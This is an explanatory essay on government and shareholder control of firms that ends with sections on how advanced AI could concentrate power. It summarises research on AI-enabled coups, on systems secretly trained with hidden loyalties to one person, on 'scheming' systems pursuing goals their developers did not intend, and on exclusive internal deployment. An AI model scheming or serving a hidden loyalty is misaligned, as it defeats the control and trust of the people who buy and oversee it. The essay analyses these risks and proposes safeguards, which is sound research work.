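The leading case is *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation* (1995). Amtrak, the passenger railway that Congress set up in 1970, refused to display a billboard by the artist Michael Lebron that attacked the politics of the Coors brewing family. The Supreme Court held that a corporation is part of the government for such purposes if the government created it by special law, did so to pursue public objectives, and keeps permanent authority to appoint most of its directors. Amtrak met all these conditions. Congress had declared in the statute that Amtrak was not a government agency, but the Court held that it could not release Amtrak from the Constitution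 by saying so. (Lebron lost in the end, because an appeals court accepted Amtrak's practice of keeping political advertising off that billboard.)

Under this test, how the government came to control the app matters more to the host's case than how much control it has. If Congress had founded the app as a public broadcaster, she would have a good case. If the government bought 60% of an existing company, a court might treat the app as private because the government did not create it. A company can also count as private if the government's control is temporary. In 2017 an appeals court ruled that the Constitution did not bind the mortgage company Fannie Mae, which the government had been running since 2008, because the government's control was not permanent.

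The host could instead try to show that officials caused this particular decision. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously let the National Rifle Association pursue a claim against Maria Vullo, New York's former chief financial regulator. The association said she had offered to overlook an insurer's unrelated violations if the insurer stopped doing business with gun groups. The justices held that officials may try to persuade a company but may not threaten it into punishing someone else's speech. In 2025 an appeals court still protected Vullo from paying damages because the law had not been clear enough when she acted.

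A call from a majority shareholder is harder to challenge than Vullo's alleged offer. The caller need not mention a penalty, because the chair knows who elects the directors, and a shareholder can normally replace directors lawfully. The host could argue that the government may not dismiss most of its employees for their politics, even where it could dismiss them for no reason, and that it should be no freer to use its shares against her. That argument seems right, but neither case settles the question.

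She would also have to prove that she lost the programme because of the call. In *Murthy v. Missouri*, decided a few weeks after *Vullo*, people whose posts had disappeared from social media sued officials who had pressed the platforms to remove such material. The Court dismissed the case because the plaintiffs could not trace the removals to the officials, even though they had emails between the officials and the platforms, which she might not have.

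### A shareholder who can dismiss the regulators

An agency that regulates a company may have to do things that lower the company's share price, and if the government owns part of the company, it loses money when that happens. *The Shareholder President*, a law review article written after the Intel deal, argues that this conflict of interest has become much more dangerous because the president can now control the agencies.

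In the article's hypothetical case, a chemical company partly owned by the government has hidden evidence that its best-selling cleaning product causes cancer. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices what companies tell investors, opens an investigation. The president has boasted about the investment and faces an election, so he tells the SEC's chairman to close the case or lose his job. In the past, the chairman could have refused and continued the investigation, because the law was thought to protect the heads of such agencies from being fired without good cause.

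The article made its prediction about that protection before the Supreme Court ruled on the matter. On 29 June 2026 the Court held by six votes to three, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, that Trump had acted lawfully when he dismissed two members of the Federal Trade Commission without cause. Chief Justice John Roberts left an exception only for an agency that "exercises no part of the executive power", as quoted in National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey’s Executor* (2026). The ruling reaches more than two dozen agencies, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court expands presidential firing power, overturning 90-year-old ruling*, though Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor whom Trump had also tried to remove, kept her post for the time being.

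The president's interest in Intel's share price is easy to measure. The Los Angeles Times put the government's holding, including shares still in escrow, at $27.1 billion on 1 December 2026, down from $61.7 billion at the end of June. If news of an accounting investigation cut Intel's share price by a tenth, the holding would lose another $2.7 billion, and a president who had called the deal a triumph would have to explain the loss.

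The article gives only hypothetical examples and names no investigation that a president has closed to protect a shareholding. European utilities provide some real evidence, because governments there apparently pressed regulators to favour companies the governments partly owned, even though they could not dismiss the regulators at will.

A president can also lean on regulators to help a donor's company in which the government owns no stake. And the article concedes that the Justice Department, which can bring many of the same cases as the SEC, was never independent in the way the SEC was. But a government stake lets the president publicly justify the help as protecting the taxpayers' investment, which sounds far better than protecting a friend, and the president may even believe it.

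Defenders of the ruling see it as a gain for accountability. *Supreme Court Gives Trump 'King-Like' Power to Purge Independent Agencies* (Common Dreams, 2026) quotes Roberts as writing that agency heads exercise the president's power and so must answer to him. Voters can remove a president, while few could name a member of the Federal Trade Commission. This is a good argument about decisions voters can see, but they cannot punish a president for an investigation he ended before they had heard of it.

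### Europe's rulings on golden shares

European courts have struck down many special government rights over companies, though they did so to protect investors. EU law forbids member states from restricting the movement of capital between countries, and these rights can make foreigners less willing to buy a company's shares.

A German law of 1960 limited every Volkswagen shareholder to 20% of the votes and raised the majority needed for major decisions from 75% to more than 80%. It also gave the federal government and the state of Lower Saxony two supervisory board seats each, as long as they held shares. In 2007 the EU's Court of Justice ruled against this arrangement. Germany dropped the voting limit and the reserved seats but kept the higher majority, and in 2013 the court accepted that this complied with its ruling. Lower Saxony, with about 20% of the votes, can therefore still block major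 decisions.

Portugal held 500 golden shares in Portugal Telecom. In June 2010 it used them to block the €7.15 billion sale of the company's stake in a Brazilian mobile operator to Spain's Telefónica, although about three-quarters of the votes cast were in favour. Eight days later the European Court of Justice ruled that the golden shares were unlawful. Telefónica bought the stake that summer for €7.5 billion.

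The news app's host could not have relied on either ruling. Both protected people who wanted to buy shares, and a government that buys 60% of an app at the market price, with no special rights, does not violate them. Even so, the rulings most strictly limit the kind of control that is easiest to misuse, a veto held by a state that bears little or none of the cost.

The European Court of Justice allows golden shares under conditions that resemble the protections in a good regulation. In 2002 it upheld Belgium's vetoes over two gas companies because the government could oppose only specified decisions about strategic assets, within fixed time limits, and had to give formal reasons that a court could review. U.S. Steel's golden share also covers only specified decisions. But a refusal by the president might be very hard to challenge, because the law on foreign takeovers largely shields his decisions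 from the courts.

### What ownership can do that rules cannot

Regulators sometimes fail in ways that ownership might repair. A regulator whose staff hope to work for the dominant news app will not write strict rules for it, but an owner can replace the app's management without the regulator's help. Ownership can also give a government information. When the American government built the Tennessee Valley Authority's power stations in the 1930s, the project's supporters hoped to learn what electricity cost to produce and use that figure to judge private companies' prices. Buying one of those companies would not necessarily have taught the government as much, because the old managers would have kept the accounts.

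Regulatory capture is a weaker reason to replace regulation with state ownership than it seems, because a company with enough influence to dominate its regulator may also be able to dominate the ministry that holds its shares, as Venezuela's oil managers did for a quarter of a century. State ownership helps if the company has captured only the regulator and ministers still want to act.

A better argument is that an owner who gives a foolish order loses part of his own investment, while companies and their customers bear most of the cost of an agency's foolish rule. The United States put nearly $50 billion into General Motors during the financial crisis for a stake of roughly 60%, and lost roughly $10 billion when it sold, according to Fortune (2025). The loss came from a rescue rather than from meddling, but it appeared in public accounts and the government had to defend it.

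The risk of losing public money restrains officials less with the newer American stakes, because the government paid nothing for its golden share in U.S. Steel and got its Intel shares largely for grants it had already promised. If officials reduce the value of these holdings, they shrink a gain, which politicians find easier to explain than a loss.

### Which safeguards would work

Governments that want the benefits of ownership have tried several ways to limit its political use. The rescues of 2008 and 2009 combined most of them.

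A government with non-voting shares cannot vote to replace directors. *The Shareholder President* recounts that the government took $20 billion of non-voting preferred stock in Bank of America. Before the Intel deal, Lutnick said the government would hold non-voting shares there too, Fortune reported. The government instead received voting shares and promised to support the board, with exceptions. Non-voting stock would have been better, since it would not have protected Intel's directors from the company's other shareholders. But it would not have reduced the conflict over regulation, because a president with non-voting shares still wants the price to rise.

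Putting a government's shares in a trust can keep politicians from controlling them, but it leaves politicians other means of pressure, as it did at AIG. The government held 77.9% of the votes, and in early 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York placed them with three trustees who were not serving officials. The trustees had to vote in the Treasury's financial interest but had discretion over how to do it. The New York Fed was still AIG's largest lender, however, and the Treasury had a say over executives' pay. When AIG's bonuses caused a scandal that March, Congress summoned officials from both the New York Fed and the Treasury.

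A trust also looks less secure after *Slaughter*. If Congress made the trustees public officials, a president might claim the right to dismiss them. Private trustees under a contract would probably be safer, although the government that signed the contract could try to renegotiate it.

The OECD recommends giving the state's shares to a different part of government from the one that regulates the company. That separation can be effective in most European countries, but in Washington both parts now answer to the president. In Intel's case there is not even a formal separation, since the Commerce Department both holds the shares and administers export controls on chips. Another level of government can hold the shares instead, as Lower Saxony does at Volkswagen, so that the shareholder cannot dismiss the national regulator. This arrangement also has risks. In 2015, during Volkswagen's diesel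 emissions scandal, Lower Saxony's premier sent the company a draft of his speech on the subject before he gave it, saying he wanted the facts checked.

Disclosure works best when the government does not control the people who do it. In 2008 Congress created its own panel to report on the bank rescues every 30 days, and had its auditor, the Government Accountability Office, monitor the programme. *Slaughter* does not let a president dismiss either, because neither belongs to the executive branch. It offers no such protection to the special inspector general whom Congress also created. Norway's fund publishes its votes, but this does not disclose any instructions given by telephone. To cover those, a law could void any decision made on an unpublished government instruction, just as U.S. Steel's charter voids decisions made without the government's consent. Companies would then have a reason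 to insist on written instructions, though they would still need the courage to publish them.

Exit dates limit how long the other safeguards have to hold. The bank and car rescues began with an understanding that the government would sell, and it sold most of its holdings within a few years. The Intel deal has no exit date. A fixed deadline can force a sale at a bad price, and a temporary stake may leave people like the host without constitutional protection, as the Fannie Mae ruling suggests, but having no deadline is worse. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac came under government control as an emergency measure in 2008 and were still under it in 2025, when Lawfare reported that Trump wanted to return them to private owners.

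## Why advanced AI would raise the stakes of controlling a firm

Most safeguards against a controlling shareholder depend on someone being willing to refuse. A director has to insist on a written instruction, or a trustee has to vote against the minister. Ordinary staff can refuse too. Many of NTV's journalists left after Gazprom took over, and the strike at PDVSA made control of the company very costly for Chávez.

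An owner whose staff were AI systems might not have this problem. The argument that advanced AI would make control of a firm more valuable, and more dangerous, has five premises:

1. Rulers and owners have needed many people's cooperation to get things done.
2. Those people can refuse, and the people at the top have to allow for that.
3. AI systems could do most of these people's work.
4. Such systems would obey whoever controls them.
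5. A few companies will control the most capable systems.

If all five premises hold, whoever controls those companies could also control work that millions of soldiers, officials, journalists and engineers do now. The first premise has the best evidence, and the fourth is the most doubtful.

### The people who can refuse

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) points out that states need citizens to run their offices, pay their taxes and fight their wars. Even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its police. The paper draws on the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that this need made governments more responsive, because a state that wants skilled workers and willing soldiers has reason to build schools and extend political rights. Companies also depend on people, as workers and customers. Wages have made up about 60% of American national income for over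 a century, and consumer spending about 70%.

States that live on oil offer some evidence of what happens when governments need their citizens less. These governments need little tax from citizens, who then take less part in politics, and they can use oil money to buy the loyalty of the army and the rich. Venezuela fits this description fairly well. Norway doesn't, but it had a strong parliament and independent courts before it found oil, and its citizens still pay high taxes. The comparison suggests that a state that doesn't need its people can neglect them, but not that it always will.

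Some seizures of power have failed because people refused to take part. In August 1991 senior Soviet officials tried to remove Mikhail Gorbachev and gave up after three days, partly because soldiers would not storm the Russian parliament. A plot is also more likely to be exposed if it needs many helpers, just as a dissenter is more likely to be published if there are many possible publishers. If each helper independently has a 1% chance of exposing the plot, the chance that at least one does so is 3% with three helpers, 26% with 30 and 95% with 300.

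But people usually obey. American troops helped to break the Pullman strike, and Kulveit and colleagues concede that states which depended on human cooperation still seized property and committed genocide. People who all fear the same police also don't decide independently whether to help. Refusal is therefore a weak check on most abuses. It mainly makes total control harder to achieve, as it did for Chávez, although he still won.

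### Work without workers

Earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left the rest to people. A calculator did the sums, but someone still had to know which sums to do. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could take over the rest as well. Training a hundred experts takes years, but a company that needs them could instead copy an AI system for the price of the computing power. Once its competitors do this, the company has to follow or lose business.

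AI's capacity for intellectual work is growing more than 500 times as fast as humanity's, according to MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. Their estimate of progress in the best models, as of early 2025, combines three trends:

- The computing power used in the largest training runs grew about 4.5 times a year.
- Better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given result by a factor of about three a year.
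- Improvements made after the main training added perhaps another factor of three, though this is an informal estimate by the AI company Anthropic.

They write that these trends together had the same effect as computing power growing more than thirtyfold a year. The figures are rough. For 2022 to 2024, the 90% range for the first trend alone was 1.5 to 11.8 times a year.

AI systems already do some of this work. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) notes that Google had used AI to generate more than a quarter of its new code. That figure is from 2024 and looks modest now that models are much better. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) lists systems that screen job applicants, decide on loans and trade on financial markets with little human involvement.

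These are still tasks within larger organisations that people run. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (October 2026), Sienicki and Sienicki caution that many catastrophe scenarios depend on capabilities that nobody has yet demonstrated. The wage figures also count against premise 3. Workers' share of national income hardly changed during a century in which machines took over most farm work and much factory work, because people found other things to do. Kulveit and colleagues reply that people moved into work that required thought, and that AI may leave them no other kind of work to move into. Their argument is plausible, but past data cannot test it.

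A plotter would need to replace only the people whose refusal could stop him, and there may be far fewer of them than there are workers in the economy. An oil company can often manage without its accountants for a month, but not without the people who keep the wells running. AI could therefore weaken people's power to refuse well before it put most of them out of work.

### Whom the systems would obey

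Officials sometimes build their own followings, take bribes or refuse orders out of conscience. Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to want AI systems partly because these systems would do none of those things, provided their controllers really do control them.

A company can train its AI systems to refuse unlawful orders, as a good employee would. But it can also retrain a system that refuses, and it cannot change an employee's conscience that way. The protection therefore depends on who decides what the company trains its systems to do. The law leaves most of those decisions open, so they fall under residual control, and a shareholder with enough votes can put people in charge who will train the systems as he likes. Retraining might take only a few engineers, and outsiders might not notice.

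AI systems may not reliably obey the people who control them, though. Stix and colleagues worry about "scheming", their term for a system secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues argue that some advanced systems are already centres of power in their own right, alongside people, states and companies. Their examples are better evidence of influence than of independence, since a bank that dislikes how its software chooses borrowers, for instance, can switch it off.

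Unreliable AI systems give a careful plotter a reason to hesitate, which makes everyone else a little safer. But if the plotter goes ahead anyway, unreliability protects the public only if the systems fail by refusing to help. A ruler who replaced his soldiers with AI systems would have removed the people who could fight those systems if they followed someone else's aims, or aims that nobody had chosen. If premise 4 fails, the only result might be that the wrong person, or no person, ends up with the power.

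### Three routes to a coup

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, examines how a small group, such as heads of state, military officials or the leaders of AI companies, might use AI to seize power. The report identifies three situations as the most worrying.

AI systems that replace soldiers and officials could be loyal to one leader. A human officer owes loyalty to a constitution and may refuse an order that violates it. If a president can have AI systems made to follow his instructions regardless of the law, he no longer needs officers who agree with him.

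Hidden loyalties are a danger even when a government chooses its AI systems carefully. The systems seem to serve the army or ministry that bought them, but someone at the company has secretly trained them to serve him. If such systems help build their successors, they might pass the loyalty on, and the buyer could end up with many generations of systems, from one supplier or several, that all serve the same person.

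The remaining danger is that a few people in a company or government might have exclusive access to AI systems far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons. They would not need many human experts, so few people would be in a position to object or warn others.

These dangers require different kinds of control over a company. A head of state could obtain loyal systems as a customer, by writing the requirement into a contract or threatening a company that objects. Giving systems hidden loyalties requires influence over training, and exclusive access requires the power to decide who inside the company uses its best systems and for what. Control rights matter most for the last two, since a government or investor with a majority of the votes can appoint the people who oversee training and access.

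Davidson and his co-authors suggest that companies train AI systems to refuse to help with a coup, whoever asks, and let outside experts check them for hidden loyalties. They also suggest that armed forces buy from more than one developer, and that several independent parties have access to the strongest systems.

The argument rests on scenarios, because no one has yet carried out such a coup. Past coups are an uncertain guide, since their rarity in rich democracies is reassuring only if the reasons for it will still apply. AI weakens the protection if coups have been rare because too many people would refuse to take part, but the protection may survive better if the reason is that most citizens and leaders accept elections as the way to decide who governs.

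### Systems that only the company can use

Exclusive access might arise without anyone planning a coup. Stix and colleagues, most of whom work at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, studied internal deployment, in which a company makes a system available only inside the company. A company has good reason to do this with its best system. If the system can do the work of AI researchers, it can help build a better one, which does that work even better. The leading company pulls further ahead, and it may prefer not to sell its advantage to competitors.

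They fear that a company could gain great power this way before the public or the government noticed, and that this could disrupt democratic institutions. They acknowledge that outsiders know very little about how companies use AI internally. That is a good reason for disclosure, but it also means they cannot show how close any company is to such a lead.

The law may already apply to these systems. Stix and colleagues examined more than 20 passed and proposed legal texts from the United States and the EU, and found that "deploy" could cover more than a public or commercial release in most of them. Some explicitly included internal use. This counts against premise 1 of the general case for ownership, that control rights reach further than rules. Regulators might have the authority they need, but they can hardly use it on a system they don't know exists.

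Stix and colleagues want companies to limit who may use their best systems internally, create a board and a team to oversee that use, and tell selected government agencies what the systems can do. Telling the agencies is probably the most valuable step. If the company's directors appoint the overseers, a shareholder who can replace the directors can get the overseers replaced too.

MacAskill and Moorhouse list human takeover "by whoever controls superintelligence" among the main challenges of very fast technological progress, distinct from the danger of AI takeover. They think AI could compress a century of progress into a decade. Courts and parliaments would not speed up to match. The steel companies defeated Truman's seizure of their mills in less than two months, which was fast for a court case. At ten times the present pace, two months would bring as much change as 20 months do now, and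 a ruling might come too late to matter.

They conclude that some protections, such as agreements to share power, have to be in place beforehand. They also want data centres and the essential parts of the chip supply chain spread across democratic countries, and many parties to keep access to the best systems.

### Losing power without a plot

Kulveit and colleagues describe how people could lose power even if nobody tries to take it from them. People influence governments and companies openly, by voting and choosing what to buy. They also have influence because governments and companies need them. This second influence is easy to overlook because no one has seen a society without it. If governments and companies come to need people less, it fades, and votes and purchases become easier to ignore.

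An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen while people stay just as well off. Wages start at 60% of national income, as in the United States. AI then triples output while wages stay at their original level, and the government taxes all income at 30%.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| National income | 100 | 300 |
| Wages | 60 | 60 |
| Tax revenue | 30 | 90 |
| Tax revenue from wages | 18 | 18 |
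| Share of revenue from wages | 60% | 20% |

Advanced AI could leave a government getting most of its money from profits, even if nobody's pay fell and the government could afford much better services. If a few AI companies earned most of those profits, ministers would have to worry about upsetting them, as British ministers did with the East India Company once it was paying the treasury.

Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In their more extreme version, people cannot afford basic necessities in a very rich economy, because AI systems make more profitable use of land and energy. They expect the losses to reinforce one another. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of that profit to influence politicians and public opinion, which helps them replace more workers.

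Pensioners are a difficulty for this account. Most do no paid work and many pay little tax, yet politicians in democracies court them because they vote, so people can evidently have political influence without being needed economically. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that elections themselves depend on people who count the votes and on police who would refuse to help overturn the result. But then the danger comes mainly from replacing officials and police, and a country could keep people in those jobs while letting AI do most others.

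*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes accounts like *Gradual Disempowerment* for assuming uninterrupted progress in AI. If millions of people lost their jobs, they might well vote to interrupt it. But disempowerment could continue without further progress once AI had become cheaper than people for most work, so a pause would help more if it came early.

Owners are not certain to win either, because controlling a firm might give them great power only for a while. Kulveit and colleagues think AI systems could end up making many decisions that are too fast and complicated for any human to follow or oversee. Shareholders in such a company would still have the legal right to choose its directors, but the directors might not understand the decisions well enough to change them.

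### How many companies, and how many countries

Akimitsu measures how concentrated each layer of the AI industry is, using an index common in competition policy. The index squares each participant's share of a market and adds up the results:

index = 10,000 × (s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …)

A market with one firm scores 10,000 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, and a market with four equal firms scores 2,500. American antitrust agencies call a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800. Dividing 10,000 by the score gives the number of equal-sized participants that would produce it, which is easier to picture.

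| Layer | Largest share | Index | Equal-sized participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier AI models | 19% (one provider) | 1,149 | 8.7 |
| Cloud computing | 63% (three firms) | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Chip design software | 74% (three firms) | 2,030 | 4.9 |
| High-bandwidth memory for AI chips | about 57% (one firm) | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Cobalt refining | 79% (China) | 6,241 | 1.6 |
| Advanced chip packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
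| Rare-earth processing | 90% (China) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Graphite processing | 93% (China) | 8,649 | 1.2 |
| Gallium production | 99% (China) | 9,804 | 1.0 |
| Machines that print the most advanced chips | 100% (ASML) | about 10,000 | 1.0 |

Premise 5 looks wrong on these figures, because the companies that provide AI models are the least concentrated part of the industry. The most concentrated parts are earlier in the supply chain and get little public attention.

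The two ends of the AI supply chain bring different kinds of power. ASML, the Dutch maker of the machines that print chips, can refuse to sell one, which may keep a customer from making the most advanced chips. But it can't control what anyone's AI system does, so its position resembles that of a shareholder with a veto. A company that trains models can decide what they do, which is closer to the position of a majority owner. The power to block is highly concentrated, and so far much more so than the power to give orders.

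Blocking power can still be considerable. China began requiring licences for gallium exports in 2023 and banned sales to the United States in 2024. Gallium is a negligible part of a chip's cost, so a higher price hardly matters to the buyer, but without gallium a chipmaker cannot make the chips that need it. Akimitsu adds that China has this control because it built refineries, not because of its geology, so other countries can reduce it, though only over years.

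The figure for AI models needs more caution than the rest. It comes from OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to many companies' models, so it leaves out people who use a company's own app. It also measures how much people use each model, so the index would not change if one company kept a far better system to itself.

The same layer looks much more concentrated when developers are grouped by country. Akimitsu's index for the organisations that produce frontier models was around 490 in 2025 when he counted each developer separately. When he grouped them by nationality, it was about 2,977 in 2023 and about 5,539 in 2026, although the 2026 figure covers only part of the year. Almost all of these developers are American or Chinese. An American company that misused its systems would have several strong competitors at home. If the American government controlled those companies,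 most of the remaining competition would be in China, where it would be little help to an American dissident.

### Rivals and open models

Competition is a good answer to the fear that one company will dominate. In 2025 Chinese organisations released 79 of the 164 frontier models that Akimitsu counts, and American ones released 68. Many of the Chinese models are open-weight, meaning the developer publishes the trained model so that anyone with suitable hardware can run and change it. Shareholders cannot withdraw such a model once it has been published. Chinese open-weight models accounted for about 66% of activity on OpenRouter in July 2026, against 33% for American developers.

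Those figures show that customers have choices, but they are weak evidence of who has the best system, because customers often pick a cheaper model that is good enough. The strongest open models have usually trailed the strongest closed ones, and comparisons of released models leave out any system that a company uses only internally.

How much a lag matters depends on the speed of progress. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated that AI progress is equivalent to thirtyfold growth in computing power each year. At that rate, a system six months behind is behind by a factor of about 5.5 (30^0.5), and a system a year behind by a factor of 30. If AI speeds up research tenfold, a six-month lag becomes equivalent to five years at the present pace. Open models could therefore fall further behind in capability even if their lag in months stayed the same.

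Open models need chips and electricity to run, so a newspaper that downloads one may be able to run only a few copies, while a company with large data centres can run many thousands. Open models make it much harder for anyone to monopolise AI, which protects the newspaper's ability to work, but they do less to offset the influence of whoever owns the most computing power.

### Police and power stations

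States have a simpler hold over AI companies. Data centres are large and cannot move, and their owners have no armies. If a company tried to rule a country, the police could enter its data centres or the grid operator could cut off their power.

Companies also need permission to grow. Data centres used 4.4% of American electricity in 2023, and Akimitsu cites projections of between 6.7% and 12% by 2028. A typical new power plant waits about five years to connect to the grid, and new transmission lines can take four to eight years to build. Officials who decide on permits and connections can slow a company without owning a share in it.

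This objection is strong against the idea that a company could overthrow a capable state on its own, but it is weaker once the state relies on the company. Ukraine could not easily switch off a satellite service that its army needed, and a government whose tax office, hospitals and air defences ran on one company's AI would face the same difficulty. The objection fails if the people who control the company also run the government, because they would then control the police and the power stations as well as the AI systems.

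### From concentration to catastrophe

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a study that asked 272 experts from 37 countries to rate 24 risks from AI. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own answers. It had three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

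One of the risks was "power centralization", which the study defines as AI concentrating power and resources in certain groups, especially those that own or have access to powerful systems, and so increasing inequality.

| Power centralisation | Result |
|---|---|
| Average expected severity by 2030, from 1 to 5 | 3.47 |
| Chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 if current practices continue | 18.0% (95% interval 12.1–24.8%) |
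| The same, if governments and companies take practical precautions | 11% |
| Experts who put it among their three greatest concerns | 23.5% |

Power centralisation was the second most common of the experts' greatest concerns, behind weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%. It came fourth for severity, but the top five scores ranged only from 3.44 to 3.49, so its exact position means little.

The 18% figure is the chance of a catastrophe, which the study defined to include "authoritarian lock-in" but also a financial loss of more than $100 billion, around a thousandth of the world's yearly output. An expert who expected AI to make inequality much worse could therefore have given a high figure without expecting anyone to seize power. Saeri and colleagues also warn that their experts are specialists in AI risk with no record as forecasters, and that such specialists tend to give higher probabilities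 to extreme outcomes. The study is good evidence that people who work on AI risks take this one seriously, but a poor guide to how likely it is.

The experts said that developers of general-purpose AI and governments were most responsible for addressing nearly all the risks. This is sensible for most risks but awkward for concentrated power, because developers and governments are also the most likely to gain that power. One participant observed that the organisations building AI are often the best placed to capture its benefits.

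Even if power becomes more concentrated, a catastrophe requires several further steps. Sienicki and Sienicki insist that each needs its own argument. Handing decisions to AI is not enough to make people permanently powerless. They may keep the right to take those decisions back, other ways of getting the work done, and institutions that can change the arrangement, and all of these would have to fail.

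Multiplying the probabilities supports their caution. If each of the five premises has an 80% chance of being true given that the earlier ones are, there is a 33% chance that all five are true. At 60% each, the chance is 8%. But this calculation leaves out other routes. Even if premise 5 fails because no small group of companies controls the best systems, a government could still take control of all the companies in its country.

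Whether people could recover lost power depends partly on what they can still do without AI. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to stop learning skills once they think AI will soon replace them, so a government that regretted automating its tax office might find few people able to run it. Parliament was able to end the East India Company's rule over Bengal, after 93 years, because Britain had officials, revenue and troops that the company did not supply.

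## Who controls the leading AI companies

Whoever can replace an AI company's directors can decide who trains its systems and what those systems will refuse to do. At Google, Meta and xAI, one or two founders have that power. OpenAI and Anthropic have given much of it to bodies that are supposed to put the public ahead of investors.

| Company | Who holds control | Share of profits | Share of votes | Board appointments | Vetoes |
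|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google (owned by Alphabet) | Larry Page and Sergey Brin | Roughly a tenth | About 52% | All, if they vote together | Anything that needs a shareholder vote |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | About 13% | About 61% | All | Anything that needs a shareholder vote |
| xAI (owned by SpaceX) | Elon Musk | A little over 40% of SpaceX before the merger | Almost 80% before the merger | All | Anything that needs a shareholder vote |
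| OpenAI | OpenAI Foundation | 26% in October 2025; about 22% by March 2026 | Special shares for choosing directors | All | Its safety committee can halt a release |
| Anthropic | Seven co-founders | About 9% | 50.1%, plus their ordinary shares | Three of seven | Anything that needs a general shareholder vote |
| Anthropic | Long-Term Benefit Trust | None | None on general matters | Four of seven | None |

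The Google and Meta figures come from the companies' 2025 statements to shareholders, and the SpaceX figures from older filings with the US communications regulator. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO* notes that SpaceX now owns xAI. SpaceX sold shares to the public in June 2026, but the sale concentrated power in Musk's hands, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*.

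Two of the profit shares are estimates. The business news site Nairametrics reports that OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion. The new shares therefore made up about 14% of the company, which would have cut the Foundation's stake from 26% to about 22% if it bought none of them. According to figures in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, Anthropic's founders together have about 1.7 billion shares, including some stock options. The company has about 18 billion shares, counting all options and awards.

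Zuckerberg and Musk are very hard to dismiss because each can replace the directors who would have to do it. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, lacks that power, but only Page and Brin could force the board to remove him. The founders of DeepMind, the AI laboratory Google bought in 2014, spent years negotiating for a legal structure that would limit Google's control over their most powerful systems. Google ended the talks in 2021.

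### The OpenAI Foundation

OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity and from 2019 raised investors' money through a subsidiary. In December 2024 it proposed to give the charity a large shareholding but no control over the business. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, supervise charities and could have asked a court to stop the plan. OpenAI dropped the plan in May 2025 after talks with both.

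In the recapitalisation of October 2025, the subsidiary became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. The charity became the OpenAI Foundation, which alone can appoint the company's directors and can also remove them. It keeps these rights however small its shareholding becomes.

The attorneys general agreed not to oppose the change on several conditions:

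- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only its mission, and not shareholders' profits.
- The Foundation's safety and security committee can halt the release of a model, even one that passes the company's own risk tests.
- The committee's chair, initially the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may not be a director of the company but may attend its board meetings.
- Within a year, at least two of the Foundation's directors had to be people who were not also directors of the company.
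- The attorneys general must receive advance notice of significant changes to how OpenAI is governed.

When the deal closed, every Foundation director except Kolter also sat on the company's board, including the chief executive, Sam Altman. To dismiss the company's directors, they would have had to vote mostly against themselves. Requiring two outsiders on the Foundation's board improves this only slightly, because they cannot outvote the other directors.

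The Foundation's rights are still more than a promise by the company, because two public officials can go to court over them. The officials' supervision had already changed OpenAI's plans once. But they depend heavily on what OpenAI tells them, and neither office was set up to judge whether an AI model is safe to release.

### Five days in November 2023

OpenAI's charity already had full formal control of the company when the charity's board fired Altman. Investors in the subsidiary could not vote on directors, and OpenAI had told them to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation". Altman had said in June 2023 that the board could fire him and that this was important.

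On 17 November, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They gave few details. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI but had no seat on the board, learned of the decision shortly before the public did. Three days later it offered jobs to Altman and any colleagues who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. By the end of 21 November, Altman had an agreement to return, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him were to leave the board.

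No court reversed Altman's dismissal. A law firm that later reviewed it for OpenAI concluded that the board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. The directors had the legal power to dismiss him, but they could not have kept the company running if its staff had left.

The staff may have thought the board was wrong, and the board had given them little reason to think otherwise. They also had money at stake, because OpenAI was preparing to let them sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion. A clearer explanation from the board might have kept more of their support. Chávez had outlasted a similar strike at PDVSA, but it badly damaged the company. Helen Toner, one of the directors, reportedly told executives that letting OpenAI collapse could be consistent with its mission, but the board did not let it collapse.

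Employees' power to refuse orders usually protects the public from whoever controls a firm, but at OpenAI it protected the chief executive from the board that was supposed to oversee him. If AI systems had been doing most of the staff's work, the board might have held out. However, a much worse board might also have held out against its staff.

### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic has two controlling shares, and neither carries any right to profits. The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds one, which lets it elect four of the seven directors. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds the other, which carries 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including the election of the other three directors. The founders' share keeps 50.1% of that vote however much stock Anthropic sells, whereas ordinary super-voting shares can lose their majority as a company issues more stock.

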